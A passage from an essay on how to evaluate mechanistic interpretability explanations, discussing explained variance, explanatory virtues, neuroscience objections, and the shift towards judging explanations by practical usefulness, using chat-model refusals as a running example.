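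It is cleaner to calculate the explained shares only from ordinary runs and score the links between levels separately. Suppose the average log-odds of refusal differ by 6 between sensitive and harmless topics, and disabling the detector cuts the difference to 1.5. The detector then accounts for 75% of the topic effect. That figure would go in a separate column and would not have to add up to 100% with any others.

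Parts of such a score already exist. In causal abstraction, each variable in the coarse account corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and changing the group must have the same effect as changing the coarse variable. The interchange interventions described earlier measure how often this holds, which gives a score for the link between one pair of levels.

Gauderis and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which a description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, to within a chosen tolerance. Matching the network's final output is not enough, and neither is calling a component "a mathematical function", which is true but trivial. Their framework also records which coarse part each finer part came from. They give definitions and proofs but don't report scores for a real model.

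Bushnaq and colleagues test whether explanations of single inputs combine into broader ones. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. The lookup table fails this test because its made-up pieces interfere with one another. Their own decomposition only partly passes. When they searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They are unsure how much robustness to such removals is necessary, since a long enough search can find interference that would never matter in practice.

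Many detailed explanations also cover too little to count as a finer level. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a forum post, distinguishes between explaining part of a network fully and describing all of it roughly. Most circuits are explanations of the first kind. A circuit that perfectly explains 1% of the prompts may add almost nothing to the explained share on the full set, but it can still test a rough description of the whole network. For example, examining a few neurons closely provides good evidence for or against the claim that the early layers of an image network detect simple features such as curves.

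A link between the levels may also be impossible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations of a network may not lead to higher-level ones, and compare this to the difficulty of deriving the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics. Researchers could then have good explanations at two levels but no account of how they fit together.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that the explained share measures the wrong kind of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. They accept that understanding is closely related to compression, but they don't accept that every compression helps, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand.

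*Evaluating Explanations* starts from a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They give the most weight to three:

- **Simplicity**, which can mean few entities, a short description or a short program.
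- **Fruitfulness**, meaning success on data that nobody had when they wrote the explanation.
- **Being hard to vary**, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if small edits to it only make it worse.

The criterion already covers some of this. The share of variance explained on held-out data is a modest test of fruitfulness, and the share explained on new kinds of prompt is a better one. The proposed formula for being hard to vary is the logarithm of accuracy, minus complexity, and an explanation should score higher on it than similar explanations do. If complexity means description length, this score is the MDL total with the sign reversed.

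The criterion most clearly omits the virtue of unification, which means explaining many things with the same parts. Suppose a mechanism takes 500 nats to describe and saves 300 nats on refusals and 300 on flattery. A researcher who scores one behaviour at a time would reject it, even though it saves 600 nats across the two. Induction heads are a real example of a part that models reuse for many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for usually studying each circuit separately.

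Their list is useful for noticing what a single percentage leaves out, but less useful for settling disputes, because the virtues can conflict and there is no agreed way to weigh one against another. They also acknowledge that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do.

### Two objections from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about explained variance for longer, because artificial networks often predict brain activity better than hand-built theories do. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, shares Shalizi's concern that explaining variance is not the same as giving a scientific explanation. The Algonauts project, for example, set out to explain the human visual brain and lamented how much of the signal was still unexplained, but it ranked models by how well they predicted brain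 activity. Thompson classes this as description, which is essential to science but doesn't answer a "why" question.

Thompson reviews three kinds of answer to such questions. A causal explanation identifies what produces the behaviour. A functional explanation breaks an ability into simpler abilities, as a factory manager might break production into assembly-line tasks. A minimal model leaves out nearly all the detail to show what different systems have in common. For instance, neurons with very different molecular structures can respond to input current in the same way, and one simplified model explains why.

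The criterion counts omitted detail as unexplained variance that finer levels should reduce, so minimal models fit it poorly. Thompson cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's warning that we can't explain anything in every detail and should explain only the aspects we asked about. The small details of refusals therefore matter if we ask why a particular model refused a particular request, but probably not if we ask why chat models in general refuse requests about explosives. To deal with this, a researcher could state the question in advance and stop at the level needed to answer it.

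Thompson also disagrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who regard simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true. Thompson sees it as a secondary constraint that makes explanations usable, and quotes the complaint that a fixed preference for simplicity can't point to a complex truth, just as a thermometer stuck at zero can't measure the temperature. On this view, penalising length is still reasonable, but a researcher who prefers the shorter of two levels shouldn't claim that it is more likely to be right.

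Grujičić and Illari make a narrower argument in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, based on two experiments on vision. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used an artificial network to design images that drove chosen sites in monkeys' visual cortex beyond their normal maximum activity. In 2022, Sexton and Love replaced the activity of one layer of a network with recorded brain activity and checked whether the network could still recognise objects. They ran this test because two systems can share variance that is unrelated to the task.

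Grujičić and Illari accept that both experiments went beyond correlation and improved prediction or control. They conclude that neither produced an explanation, because their results conflict on which brain areas correspond to which layers. Bashivan and colleagues matched early brain areas to early layers and later areas to later layers, whereas Sexton and Love found that every area they studied best matched the later layers. These findings can't both be right if the aim is to find the mechanism of object recognition, so successful prediction hadn't narrowed down the possibilities enough.

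### Prediction as the only public test

Some people would reply that understanding is nothing more than prediction and control. Bashivan and colleagues called "the ability to use knowledge to gain improved control" an important test of understanding, though they acknowledged other views. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the general position to the pragmatist philosophers William James and John Dewey. A pragmatist regards two theories as equivalent if they give the same predictions and support the same interventions.

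The best argument for this view is that other people can check a prediction, unlike a feeling of insight. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. A field that relied on the feeling couldn't settle disagreements, which is a good reason to want a number like the explained share.

Much of the dispute disappears if "prediction" includes predicting the results of experiments inside the network. The detector and the topic rule make the same predictions on ordinary prompts but different ones when researchers alter the detector. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, also concerns prediction, since it compares the steps of an explanation with measurable activations.

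Predicting the result of every possible experiment isn't quite enough for understanding. The list of weights does that, yet nobody who has it understands the model, because no person can use it. A fairer public test would give people the explanation, a limited amount of time and no copy of the model, and ask them to predict what the model will do. People given the list of weights would then do no better than guessing, while people told "It refuses sensitive topics" would do well. The score would still be checkable, and the time limit would penalise long explanations for taking up the reader's time, which is why length matters.

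### Judging explanations by their use

A growing number of interpretability researchers prefer to judge explanations by what they help people do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to have more impact on safety using today's models.

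Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They rate actionability by how concrete and well tested the proposed action is. Their most demanding requirement is that a method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only other interpretability methods. They cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

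Some work has met this standard. In robotics, researchers traced which training demonstrations were harming a model, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Others extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues say such cases are a small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

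Usefulness also depends on the user, which fits well with having several levels. Orgad and colleagues expect policymakers to want summaries of a whole system, and developers to want analyses of individual examples and ways to change behaviour. A coarse level might be enough for a regulator but not help an engineer who is trying to fix one wrong refusal.

The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. Orgad and colleagues respond to David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research by saying that they want to judge research by its usefulness without requiring every project to have an immediate application. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, arguing that people can almost never foresee how the most important breakthroughs will help, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories.

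Proxy tasks can fail in the same way as explained variance. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports Google DeepMind's change of direction but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers must choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric. That seems too strong, because a proxy task can expose a bad explanation that looked convincing. But a method can do well on a task without anyone understanding why, so usefulness is better as a check on a series of levels than as a replacement for it.

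No published study seems to have directly tested whether explanations with a higher explained share are more useful. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built explained less variance than fully trained ones but were about as good for editing facts. However, that result concerns variance in activations, while the criterion is about variance in behaviour.

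A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write several explanations of one model's refusals that differ in explained share but are similar in length, and give each to a separate group of people or AI agents. Each group would try to predict refusals on new prompts, find rewordings that prevent a mistaken refusal, and correct the fault without changing other behaviour. If the groups with higher-scoring explanations did better on all three tasks, that would be good evidence for using the explained share as a guide to understanding. If they did better only at prediction, that would support the critics.
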